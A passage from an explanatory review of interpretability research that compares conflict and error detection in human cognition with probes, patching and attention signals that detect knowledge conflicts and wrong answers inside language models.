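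That calculation uses only averages, and the relationship could differ among images of the same kind. A proper test would record the features just before the second answer and compare them between right and wrong answers within the CI condition, where an error rate of 17.5% on 120 images would give 21 errors. It should also check whether the gap between the two highest logits predicts the errors as well as the features do. If it does, there is little reason to look for a special signal in layers 24 and 25.

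### Similar behaviour from different mechanisms

When a model does worse on incongruent items than on otherwise comparable congruent ones, the irrelevant word must have affected its processing. Behaviour can also show which feature usually determines the response and how much the prompt matters, but it cannot show that the network contains a conflict monitor. For example, the simulation by Moskovitz and colleagues reproduces the human pattern of response times in the Stroop task, but no part of the network measures conflict during a trial and strengthens control in response.

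The n-back task gives another example of the problem. A person sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. People often make mistakes on lures, which match a letter at a neighbouring position instead. Language models also wrongly report a match more often for lures than for other non-matching letters, but Hou and colleagues found that in the two-step version, models wrongly reported a match for 32.8% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people.

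A model could make errors on lures because it attends to the wrong letter, or because it attends to the right letter but other letters interfere with its decision. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested both explanations in 15 models. On most of the matches that the models missed, the parts of the attention mechanism responsible for the task were focused on the right letter, which supports interference.

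## Probes for clashes between a model's memory and its context

In a Stroop item, the competing answer comes from habit. Researchers can set up a similar competition between facts by giving a language model text that contradicts something it learned in training, which is one kind of knowledge conflict. Probes can often detect this conflict with high accuracy, but what they detect depends on how the researchers labelled the examples.

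### One question, two texts

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 language models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. An experiment with a probe adds a check and a comparison:

1. Ask the question alone, and keep it only if the model answers "Warsaw".
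2. Ask it again after the sentence "The capital of Poland is London".
3. Ask it again after the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw".
4. Record the hidden state at the last position in steps 2 and 3, repeat this for thousands of questions, and train a probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The first step matters because a model that never learned a fact has no memory for the text to contradict. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked models who wrote various books, without giving them any misleading text, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters never answered correctly. If such a model repeats a false statement about who wrote a book, it has not overridden a memory. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) applies a stricter check, keeping only questions that every tested model repeatedly answers correctly from memory. It also scores the chosen answer separately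 from whether the model mentions the conflict.

### Input conflict, response conflict and error

A probe trained on such prompts might detect input conflict, response conflict or an upcoming error. Input conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts the model's memory or itself. Response conflict, as in the simulations by Botvinick and colleagues, occurs when two incompatible answers are both active just before the model answers. An upcoming error means that the answer will be wrong. The table uses invented probabilities to show that these don't always occur together, assuming the user wants to know the real capital.

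| Text in the prompt | Learned in training | Answer probabilities | Input conflict | Response conflict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: London | Warsaw | Warsaw 0.97, London 0.02 | Yes | Low | No |
| Poland: London | Warsaw | Warsaw 0.51, London 0.47 | Yes | High | No |
| Poland: London | Warsaw | London 0.97, Warsaw 0.02 | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Australia: Sydney | Sydney | Sydney 0.97, Canberra 0.02 | No | Low | Yes |

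In the first row, the model could register the clash and still answer correctly with hardly any competition. In the last row, the model learned a common mistake that the text repeats, so it answers wrongly without any clash.

A model is sometimes right to follow the text over its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that learned that Argentina are the men's football world champions, which stopped being true when Spain beat them in the 2026 final. If a prompt reports Spain's win, the model should trust the prompt. A detector of input conflict would respond to both this prompt and the one about Poland, although only the text about Spain is correct.

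The wording of the question also affects whether a model answers from memory or from its context. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Because the false statement in the context stayed the same, a signal that measured only its disagreement with memory could not have predicted the change.

### A conflict probe in the middle layers

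Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with a probe on Llama3-8B, a model with 32 layers, in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. Their main dataset, NQ-Swap, has passages that support or contradict the remembered answer to each question. The probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state into a probability:

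probability of conflict = 1 / (1 + exp(−x · w))

Here x is the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, and w is the list of the probe's learned weights. The probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8, and reached about 90% at layer 14, before the model had produced any of its answer.

Accuracy fell slightly after that. A companion paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), also found that the signal in Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in later ones. The decline was larger for probes that read only the output of a layer's attention or MLP. The researchers conclude that later layers add no further information about the conflict.

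A second probe in the first paper predicted whether Llama3-8B would answer from the passage or from memory. Its accuracy peaked at layer 16, slightly later than the conflict probe's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict first and then chooses a source. The order of the peaks fits this account but does not show that the conflict signal leads to the choice, because a peak only marks the layer where a weighted sum best recovers the information.

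The labels for the conflict probe came from the passages, not the model's answers, so this experiment tested for input conflict. Even that interpretation needs a control. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that datasets of this kind replace a name and leave the surrounding text unchanged. A passage that places the Polish parliament in London might be detectably odd even if the model never learned Poland's capital. The model has learned nothing about invented places, so testing the probe on edited and unedited passages about them would show how much of its accuracy comes from such oddities.

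The companion paper also shows why detecting the clash is not enough to predict an error. On the conflicting NQ-Swap questions, Llama3-8B gave the passage's answer about 43% of the time, the remembered answer about 27% of the time, and an answer matching neither in the remaining cases. A perfect detector of input conflict would flag all of these questions, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones, whichever source was correct.

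Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) tested the link to errors more directly in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They trained conflict probes on the same model and dataset, reaching about 80% accuracy. When they used these probes to pick out false answers among right and wrong ones, the AUROC was close to 0.5, which is chance level. Transfer was also poor in the other direction. A probe trained to detect false answers from the logits of another model, Falcon-7B, had an AUROC of 0.655 on false answers but only 0.517 on knowledge conflicts.

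This evidence is weaker than it seems, because other models wrote the answers in the first test and Llama3-8B only read them. The test therefore did not examine whether a conflict signal precedes Llama3-8B's own mistakes. The format also changed from a passage with a question to a question with an answer, and a probe can fail on a new format even if the model still represents the conflict. The result does show that a good conflict probe cannot simply be reused to detect falsehoods.

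### Conflicts between texts in the prompt

Yang and colleagues studied prompts whose texts contradict one another. Their 5,781 items cover six types of conflict. In three of them, the model has to find the one correct answer:

- Misinformation: some of the texts are false.
- Temporal: each statement was true at a different time.
- Inferential: the contradiction appears only when the reader combines several statements.

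The other three types call for a balanced summary. The texts may take different views, describe the same thing at different levels of detail, or be about different people with the same name, such as a musician and a rugby player both called Peter Cusack.

For every item, the researchers made a version without the conflict and trained a probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell the two versions apart. For most types of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Temporal conflicts and shared names became detectable earliest, probably because dates and names appear directly in the text, while misinformation and inferential conflicts became detectable in later layers. The signal for conflicting views peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

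The paper calls this "conflict awareness", but the probes might have simply detected shorter prompts, because the researchers made the consistent versions mostly by removing texts, such as the false ones. Length does not seem to be the whole explanation, since the probe stayed near chance on news articles that differed only in emphasis and choice of facts, even though the consistent versions had lost articles too. A better control would be to remove a text that does not affect the conflict.

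Although the conflict could be detected, the same model was right on only 27.5% of the misinformation items, 24.8% of the inferential ones and 19.5% of the temporal ones. These numbers do not show how often the conflict caused the error, because some items may be too hard for the model even without a conflict. Yang and colleagues measured errors separately from their test for input conflict, and did not compare the probe's output on right and wrong answers.

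They traced part of the problem to the order of the texts, since models relied most on whichever text came first. To counter this, they recorded the model's hidden states after each text alone and after all the texts together, then shifted its activity from the combined state towards the average of the separate ones. This raised accuracy on temporal items from 19.5% to 38.7%, with smaller gains on the other two types. The model therefore failed partly because it weighed the texts badly, even though a probe could detect that they disagreed.

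### Conflicts that enter the reasoning

A conflict in the prompt does not necessarily affect how the model reasons. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate "objective" conflict, which exists in the input, from "effective" conflict, which becomes active during reasoning. They gave three vision-language models problems in which the image, the text and the model's memory disagreed in one respect. Another language model then marked passages in the written reasoning that relied on incompatible facts, and found them in 78% to 90% of responses, depending on the vision-language model.

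Probes detected the marked passages with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99 when the researchers scored each passage by its highest reading. Results for single tokens were much weaker. In the example the researchers analysed in detail, the probe missed 47% of conflict tokens and raised a false alarm on 11% of the others. At these rates, if 5% of tokens belong to a conflict, only about one in five alarms would fall on a conflict token.

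These probes test for something between input conflict and response conflict, since the incompatible facts have to appear in the reasoning but need not be two candidates for the final answer. The probe reads the hidden state while the model is writing the conflicting passage, so it may partly detect the wording of such passages.

### Clashes within a model's memory

The closest match to response conflict comes from a study of contradictory facts in a model's own memory. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote biographies of invented people and trained four small language models on them. Half of the 2,000 people had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the university they attended. They also trained a clean copy of each model without the second biographies. They gave the models prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and used the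 logit lens to measure the entropy of the next-token prediction at each layer.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in the clean copy but rose towards 1 in the other, where a second university was gaining probability. The other models showed the same pattern. The split came much later than the peak of the conflict probe in Llama3-8B, which would make sense if a disagreement with the input can be detected before the answers compete. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of their models. But the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the competition may begin earlier in a form it cannot detect.

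Pham and colleagues then changed the activity of whole attention layers, and of the individual attention heads that make up each layer, and measured how often the models' answer switched from one university to the other. The table gives the range across the four models and includes a test on real facts that change or that people dispute.

| Change to the model | Answers switched, invented people | Answers switched, real facts |
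|---|---|---|
| Replace the best single attention layer with the clean copy's activity | 21–67% | 14–43% |
| Replace the 30 heads that most support the current answer in the same way | 68–98% | 35–61% |
| Amplify the heads that most support the other answer fivefold | 84–99% | 48–78% |
| Replace only heads that matter in at least half of the items | 5–52% | 3–29% |

The most effective layers were always among the last few, so activity there helps to settle the conflict. The last row tests for a general conflict-handling circuit. The small effect suggests that there is no such circuit, and that different heads retrieve different facts, with the strongest signal determining the answer. But these sets contained only 5 to 27 heads, fewer than in the second row, which may partly explain why the effect was smaller. Pham and colleagues also did not intervene on the MLPs, and they note that a finer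 search could still find a shared circuit.

In the invented biographies, the training data support both universities equally, so neither answer is an error. The study therefore measures response conflict and how the model resolves it, but doesn't test whether conflict predicts mistakes. It also doesn't rule out a separate monitor like the conflict unit in the Stroop network, because a search for heads that push towards one answer or the other could easily miss one.

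### Misleading words in program code

Code offers a clearer standard of correctness, because running a program shows what it does. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used 45 short Python programs in three versions each. In one program, the word "even" describes code that tests for even numbers. One conflicting version changes the word to "odd", and the other changes the code to test for odd numbers.

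Four models predicted what the programs would output. Their accuracy was on average 39.7 percentage points lower on the conflicting versions, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading description. The drop probably overstates the problem for ordinary code, because the researchers kept only programs on which at least one of the models made this mistake.

To find out where the misleading word takes effect, they patched one hidden state at a time between the matching and conflicting versions. They scored each patch by how far it moved the gap between the logits of the two possible outputs:

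recovery = (gap after patching − original gap) / (gap in the other version − original gap)

Suppose the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" is 3 in the matching version and −1 in the conflicting one. If a patch raises the difference in the conflicting version from −1 to 1, it closes 2 of the 4 points between the versions, so recovery is 2 / 4 = 0.5. A recovery of 1 means that the patched model favours the other version's output as strongly as the unpatched model does on that version.

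The effect moved through the model in stages:

| Where the patch had its effect | Typical layer | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last position, where the model answers | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The first and last stages are unsurprising, because patching the changed word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word back, and patching the last position in a late layer nearly copies the answer. The middle stage is more informative, because it shows that usually only one or a few other tokens carried the information. In the program about even numbers, one of these tokens was the 0 in the code's test.

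The experiment measured errors and the preference between two outputs, but it did not isolate a conflict signal. The two versions differ both in what the changed word means and in whether the description fits the code. Information about "odd" could pass through the same stages without any part of the model representing a mismatch. Changing the description and the code together would help separate these differences, because the word would change without creating a conflict.

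The models also wrote tests for the programs. Up to 15% of their checks used inputs for which the code and the description give the same result, so these checks were correct but did not reveal the conflict.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect a network's output, as in the networks that count objects. The companion paper by Zhao and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether conflict signals affect the output. They used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activity depended on whether a model answered from the passage or from memory. In layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, they then removed features linked to using the passage and added features linked to using memory. This raised the share of memory-based answers on NQ-Swap from 27% to 48%. Steering the model the other way raised the share of passage-based answers from 43%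 to 78%.

These features affect both the choice of source and the conflict probe. When the researchers steered the model towards memory at layer 15, the probe immediately got worse at recognising conflicting prompts, and when they steered it towards the passage, the probe improved. The prompts had not changed, so the probe's output must depend partly on how strongly the passage influences the model, or on something closely related, and not only on whether the inputs disagree.

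Zhao and colleagues changed features they had chosen for their link to the answer's source and observed the effect on the probe. But they did not test whether changing the pattern that the probe reads would affect the answer, so it is unclear whether the model uses that pattern to choose a source or the pattern is a by-product of the passage's influence.

At each step, Tang and colleagues looked at the most probable next tokens and favoured those for which their probe predicted no conflict. This reduced obvious errors by about 30%. The signal was therefore useful to the researchers, but the model itself may not have used it before they added this procedure.

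To test directly whether a model uses the pattern that a conflict probe reads, researchers could remove only that pattern and leave the features linked to memory or context in place. If the model then follows false passages more often, the pattern probably helps prevent this. If nothing changes, the model may not use the pattern, or other parts of the network may compensate for its loss.

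## Internal signals that detect an error once the answer is given

Most of the conflict probes described so far read a model's hidden states before it answers. But a language model also processes its own answer, because every token it writes becomes part of its input. It could therefore detect an error after making it, as people often do just after they press the wrong button. Whether it can depends on what its confidence is based on.

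### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, define confidence as the probability that one's own choice is correct, and compare three models of how people might compute it. Suppose a person decides whether dots are moving left or right. The brain receives a noisy reading x, which averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion. The person answers "right" if x is above zero.

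In a first-order model, the reading that determines the choice also determines the confidence. If the two directions are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then:

probability of rightward motion = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

A reading of −0.2 gives rightward motion a probability of 0.40, so the person answers "left" with 60% confidence. In this model, any reading that favoured the other direction would also have changed the answer, so confidence can't fall below 50% and the person can't conclude that the choice was wrong.

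In a postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the first reading. If the first reading was -0.2 and the person chose "left", a new reading of +1.0 brings the total to 0.8. The probability of rightward motion rises to 83% and confidence in "left" drops to 17%, so the person recognises the error. The conflict theory of the ERN also relies on processing that continues after a hasty response.

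A second-order model bases its confidence on a separate reading of the evidence, which is correlated with the reading behind the choice. It uses this second reading and the choice it made to infer how likely the choice is to be right. In simulations, the model detected more errors when the second reading was precise, and fewer as the two readings became more correlated. If the readings are identical, the model becomes first-order and detects no errors. Fleming and Daw point out that the two readings conflict when the model detects an error, but the model uses this conflict to estimate the probability of an error and does not signal the conflict itself.

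In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. When there are many possible answers, even the most probable one can have a probability below 50%. If "Lima" has a probability of 0.40, "Quito" 0.35 and "Bogotá" 0.25, then by these probabilities "Lima" is more likely to be wrong than right. Output probabilities can therefore warn of an error, but if the model always picks the most probable answer, they can never indicate that a different answer is more likely to be correct.

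### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether a language model has a second-order signal. They gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions in three steps:

1. The model answers the question and picks one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. It sees the question and its answer again, and outputs Y or N to indicate whether the answer is correct.
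3. It sees its verdict as well and gives a second answer.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second. The model always output its most probable token, so this gain could not have come from random sampling.

In the second step, the model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones. About 84% of its rejections would be correct, but it would miss more than two thirds of its errors.

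Kumaran and colleagues then looked at which signals predicted whether the model would reject a wrong answer it had given. The average log probability of the answer's tokens was no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence was more predictive (AUROC 0.737). A second analysis in the same paper supports the same conclusion, with AUROCs of 0.530 and 0.703.

A probe that read the hidden state at the line break directly after the answer did much better. At that point, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the instruction to verify. At layer 30 of 62, the probe predicted the verdict on wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.958, so much of the information behind the verdict was present before the model was asked for one.

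These scores are for predicting the model's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer is correct. For correctness, output probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and stated confidence 0.74, so the more sophisticated signal was no better at finding errors. The probe's score correlated strongly with the strength of the verdict (0.91) but only moderately with correctness (0.46). Even a perfect prediction of the verdict would miss the 68% of errors that the model judges correct.

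Stated confidence unsurprisingly predicts the verdict, since both are the model's own judgements of the same answer. The result shows that the two judgements share a source other than the token probabilities, but it does not show that this source is accurate.

The model was much better at rejecting wrong answers other than its own. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it endorsed 59% of its own errors, but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of answers from an unrelated field. Its own errors are presumably the hardest to catch because they are the wrong answers it found most plausible.

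### Which errors the model can correct

The model changed 856 of its wrong answers in the third step, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither stated confidence (AUROC 0.524) nor the strength of the verdict (0.531) predicted which changes would succeed. Combining these signals with output probability gave an AUROC of 0.475, while the probe reached 0.614.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information about whether the model can correct its error. The effect is reliable but small. The probe did better on the wrong answers supplied by GPT-4o (0.81 to 0.86), for which the model could often already produce the right answer.

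They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 trivia questions, and with Gemma on pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The analysis of these pairs covers only those classed as neutral, because Gemma rarely changed its answer on the others. The last three rows of the table are AUROCs.

| | Gemma, trivia | Qwen, trivia | Gemma, sentence pairs |
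|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers endorsed | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| Wrong answers endorsed | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| Stated confidence predicts the verdict on wrong answers | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Probe predicts the verdict on wrong answers | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Probe predicts which changed answers are right | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The probe outperformed stated confidence in all three cases. But on sentence pairs the model's verdicts were poor, since it rejected almost half of its right answers. A probe trained on sentence pairs transferred well to trivia, predicting verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on sentence pairs.

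### Where the judgement forms

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), traced how Gemma arrives at its stated confidence. It blocked attention between chosen positions in groups of 12 layers. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the confidence ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the final position, where the model states its confidence, to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the final position's direct access to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control.

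This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. The result depended on a short prompt; with the original, longer one, blocking access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the many tokens in between passed the information on.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the line break carries information about confidence or only stores the model's answer, so that the model evaluates it at later positions. They moved this state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence in its answer to the other question, and a state from a high-confidence question raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the state must carry some information about confidence itself.

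The 2026 study of errors used patching to test whether the same position matters for the verdict. The researchers first hid the answer from the model by replacing the embeddings of its tokens with averages. This lowered d′, which measures how well verdicts distinguish right answers from wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means they do not distinguish them at all. The researchers then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time. In separate runs with the answer intact, they ablated single positions by replacing their hidden states with averages.

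| Position | Highest d′ after restoring it | Effect of ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 (layer 15) | d′ falls to −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89 (layer 30) | Almost none |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 (layer 35) | d′ falls to 0 (layers 40–60) |
| Two positions shortly after the line break | No recovery | Almost none |

The state at the line break is therefore enough to restore about three quarters of the lost ability, but it isn't necessary. The last token of the answer seems to carry some of the same information. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 after ablating that token alone and 0.31 after ablating the line break as well. Patching Qwen gave the same pattern.

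A probe could predict the verdict from the two positions in the last row as well, although changing them made no difference to it.

### Right answers that the model holds but does not give

A conflict monitor can detect an error only if the right answer is active alongside the wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked for the right answer in the hidden states of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, when it gave a wrong one. In one task, the prompt contained "KEY1 = [apple]" and later "KEY2 = [banana]", each followed by filler text, and then asked for KEY1. The filler repeated the competing word 12 times. In the other, the prompt gave a single key three values in turn, and the model had to give the first.

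The researchers trained a probe on the final layer to identify the right word among about 50 candidates, so chance accuracy was about 2%. They tested it on trials where the model had answered with one of the wrong candidates.

| Task | Tokens in each stretch of filler | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
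| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The probe was well above chance in all four conditions, but it found the right word in most of the errors only in the first. The model could do the task when the information was nearby in the prompt. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 two-key items right, but it got 399 right when the prompt restated the correct pair every 128 tokens.

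A word that a probe can read from the hidden state is not necessarily active as a response. In a separate run of the two-key task with 256 tokens, the right word's logit was on average 1.0 below that of the best wrong word. This made the wrong word about 2.8 times as probable, so both may well have been active as responses. With 512 tokens, the gap was 5.75, and the wrong word was typically about 300 times as probable. The probe still recovered the right word in 39% of errors under similar conditions, but the model had almost no chance of producing it, so a measure of conflict based on the logits would be low.

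The probe may also be detecting something simpler than the answer. In the two-key task, the right word and its competitor are the only two values in the prompt, so the probe could succeed if the hidden state encoded only which words the model had read and that the right one appeared less often.

Timing is another problem, because Karim and colleagues read the hidden state at the position where the model picks its answer, whereas the simulated error detector described earlier adds up conflict after the response. They also don't report whether the two words were more evenly matched on errors than on correct trials. Their experiment shows that the information needed to correct an error can be present, but it does not show the coactivation that a conflict-based detector would measure.

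### Attention divergence

Another signal comes from how a model distributes its attention. In a transformer, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights sum to one. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far these weights are from an even spread:

divergence = ln T − H

T is the number of tokens that the head can attend to, and H is the entropy of its attention weights, computed with natural logarithms. With 100 tokens, an even spread of attention gives a divergence of 0, equal attention to ten tokens gives 2.3, and attention to a single token gives 4.6. The method averages each head's divergence over the tokens of the answer.

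This calculation does not use any possible answers, so it can't directly measure response conflict. The complete detector does need some known answers, because a logistic regression trained on right and wrong responses sets the weight of each head.

Across three models, the detector separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA and about 0.84 on TriviaQA. It scored 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on school math problems.

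On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the new method scored 0.78, against 0.71 for another attention-based method, 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were. This comparison favours the new method, because the baseline scores come from another paper and because semantic entropy and perplexity need no training on labelled answers. A trained probe on hidden states, which is a fairer comparison, scored slightly higher than the new method on TriviaQA (0.850 against 0.835) but lower on TruthfulQA (0.823 against 0.906), where the sample was only 216 questions.

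Part of the signal is present before the model answers. Divergence had an AUROC of 0.767 on TriviaQA when computed over the prompt alone, compared with 0.871 over the answer. The prompt score can't come from detecting an error, because the model hasn't answered yet. It may reflect how hard the question is, so experiments need separate controls for difficulty.

The meaning of divergence is also unclear. Wrong answers had more moments of extremely concentrated attention, which might occur when a head attends mostly to a misleading word. But the most useful heads varied between datasets, and the probe selected no head in all three models. Van Dijk therefore presents the result as a way to predict errors and makes no claim about what causes them.

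### How this compares with error detection in people

Yeung and Summerfield (2012) conclude in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that people's confidence and their ability to notice errors both rely on processing after a decision, within the systems that made it. Gemma fits this description in a broad sense, because at the line break the same network that produced the answer runs through all its layers again with the complete answer as input.

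Gemma seems to differ from the flanker simulation, where the detector measures competition between the two responses. The competition before Gemma's answer appears to have little effect on its stated confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues changed activity at the position where the model picks the answer's first token, its stated confidence stayed the same. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

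The improvement also has a different source. The flanker network recovers from noise because it keeps processing the letters, whereas Gemma receives no new evidence about the question after it answers and has no random choice to undo. Kumaran and colleagues compare Gemma's evaluation of its answer to recognition, as when someone who can't recall a name can still tell that a suggested name is wrong. Finding an answer and judging a given answer are different computations, so they can give conflicting results even when they use the same knowledge.

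The model's corrections support this comparison. According to the conflict theory, a system detects an error because the right response becomes active, so it should often be able to correct the error. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, but only about a third of the new answers were right. In most cases, it seems to have detected that the answer did not fit without having a correct one available.

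To test the conflict theory directly, researchers could measure how strongly the hidden state at the line break supports the right answer and the answer the model gave, then check whether both are active mainly after errors. If the right answer is usually absent when the model rejects a wrong one, the rejection must be based on something else.

The experiments also don't show that models use the signal to correct errors unprompted. People often correct a wrong key press without prompting, but here the researchers asked for the verdict and then for a second answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the signal to abandon a mistaken line of thought, but they did not test this.

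### Confident errors without conflict

A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia gives that answer with hardly any competition from other answers. When it then reads its answer, it evaluates it using the same false belief, so again no conflict arises.

Fleming and Daw's model assumes that both readings vary around the truth, so one can correct a random error in the other. But a false belief shifts both readings in the same wrong direction, so a second look can't correct it. A more precise confidence reading would then make the system more certain of its error.

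Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind. They called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in 15 random samples. On science questions, other errors became much less common as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, but self-consistent errors did not. The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, across four models and two datasets.

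| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model asked whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy can even do worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, since the model's right answers sometimes vary more than these errors do. The probe's score shows that some of these errors can be detected from the hidden states even when no competition is visible in the output. But the probe was trained on labelled errors, and it scored lower on a dataset it had not been trained on (0.69 to 0.79).

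A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it knows the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first checked that a model reliably answered a question correctly, then changed the prompt in ways that kept the meaning but could lead to a wrong answer. They report rates of 9% to 43% for these high-certainty errors. To check that the knowledge was there, they shifted the model's hidden states in a direction meant to make its answers more factual. This removed up to 22% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but less than 8% of those where the knowledge seemed to be missing.

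An internal check might catch an error when the model has learned the right answer, even if that answer did not compete with the one it gave. If the model never learned the right answer, the check has to rely on indirect signs, such as features that unfamiliar questions share. Information from outside the model is more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, which explains why hidden states from a second model helped.

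## Tests that separate errors from difficulty and length

A probe trained on right and wrong answers can classify them well without detecting any errors. Models get hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, and they usually give longer answers to hard questions. A probe that learns to recognise hard questions or long answers will therefore still score right and wrong answers differently.

If a model makes 5 errors on 100 easy questions and 45 on 100 hard ones, a detector that can only tell hard questions from easy ones would flag 45 of the 50 errors and 55 of the 150 right answers. Its AUROC would be 0.77, about as high as some of the error detectors described so far, even though it uses no information about the answers themselves. Time on task causes a similar problem in brain imaging.

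### Reasoning length and human response times

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues compared effort in people and reasoning models. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave both the same seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids, then timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation between people's times and DeepSeek-R1's token counts averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 across types, although the second figure is based on only seven averages.

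Some of this correlation could arise because longer problems take longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length correlated with human response time at 0.669. After the researchers removed the effect of length from both response time and token count, a clear correlation remained for models such as GPT-OSS-120B. It was about the same when they kept only items that both people and the model got right. Token counts therefore track difficulty even among correct answers, so a long response does not by itself indicate an error.

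Critics have objected that models may simply be wordy. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B wrote long responses even to trivial problems such as 2 + 2. To test this objection, they compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as one-digit and two-digit versions. Two models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, so length follows fairly small differences in difficulty. Hu and Wang also found that the correlation between response length and human response times stayed the same when they changed the models' effort setting. This is a weak test, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic.

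Conflict may also lengthen reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research in which reasoning models used more tokens on information that contradicted a common association. If so, conflict, effort and errors can increase together in models, as they do in people during the Stroop task.

### Comparing two answers to the same question

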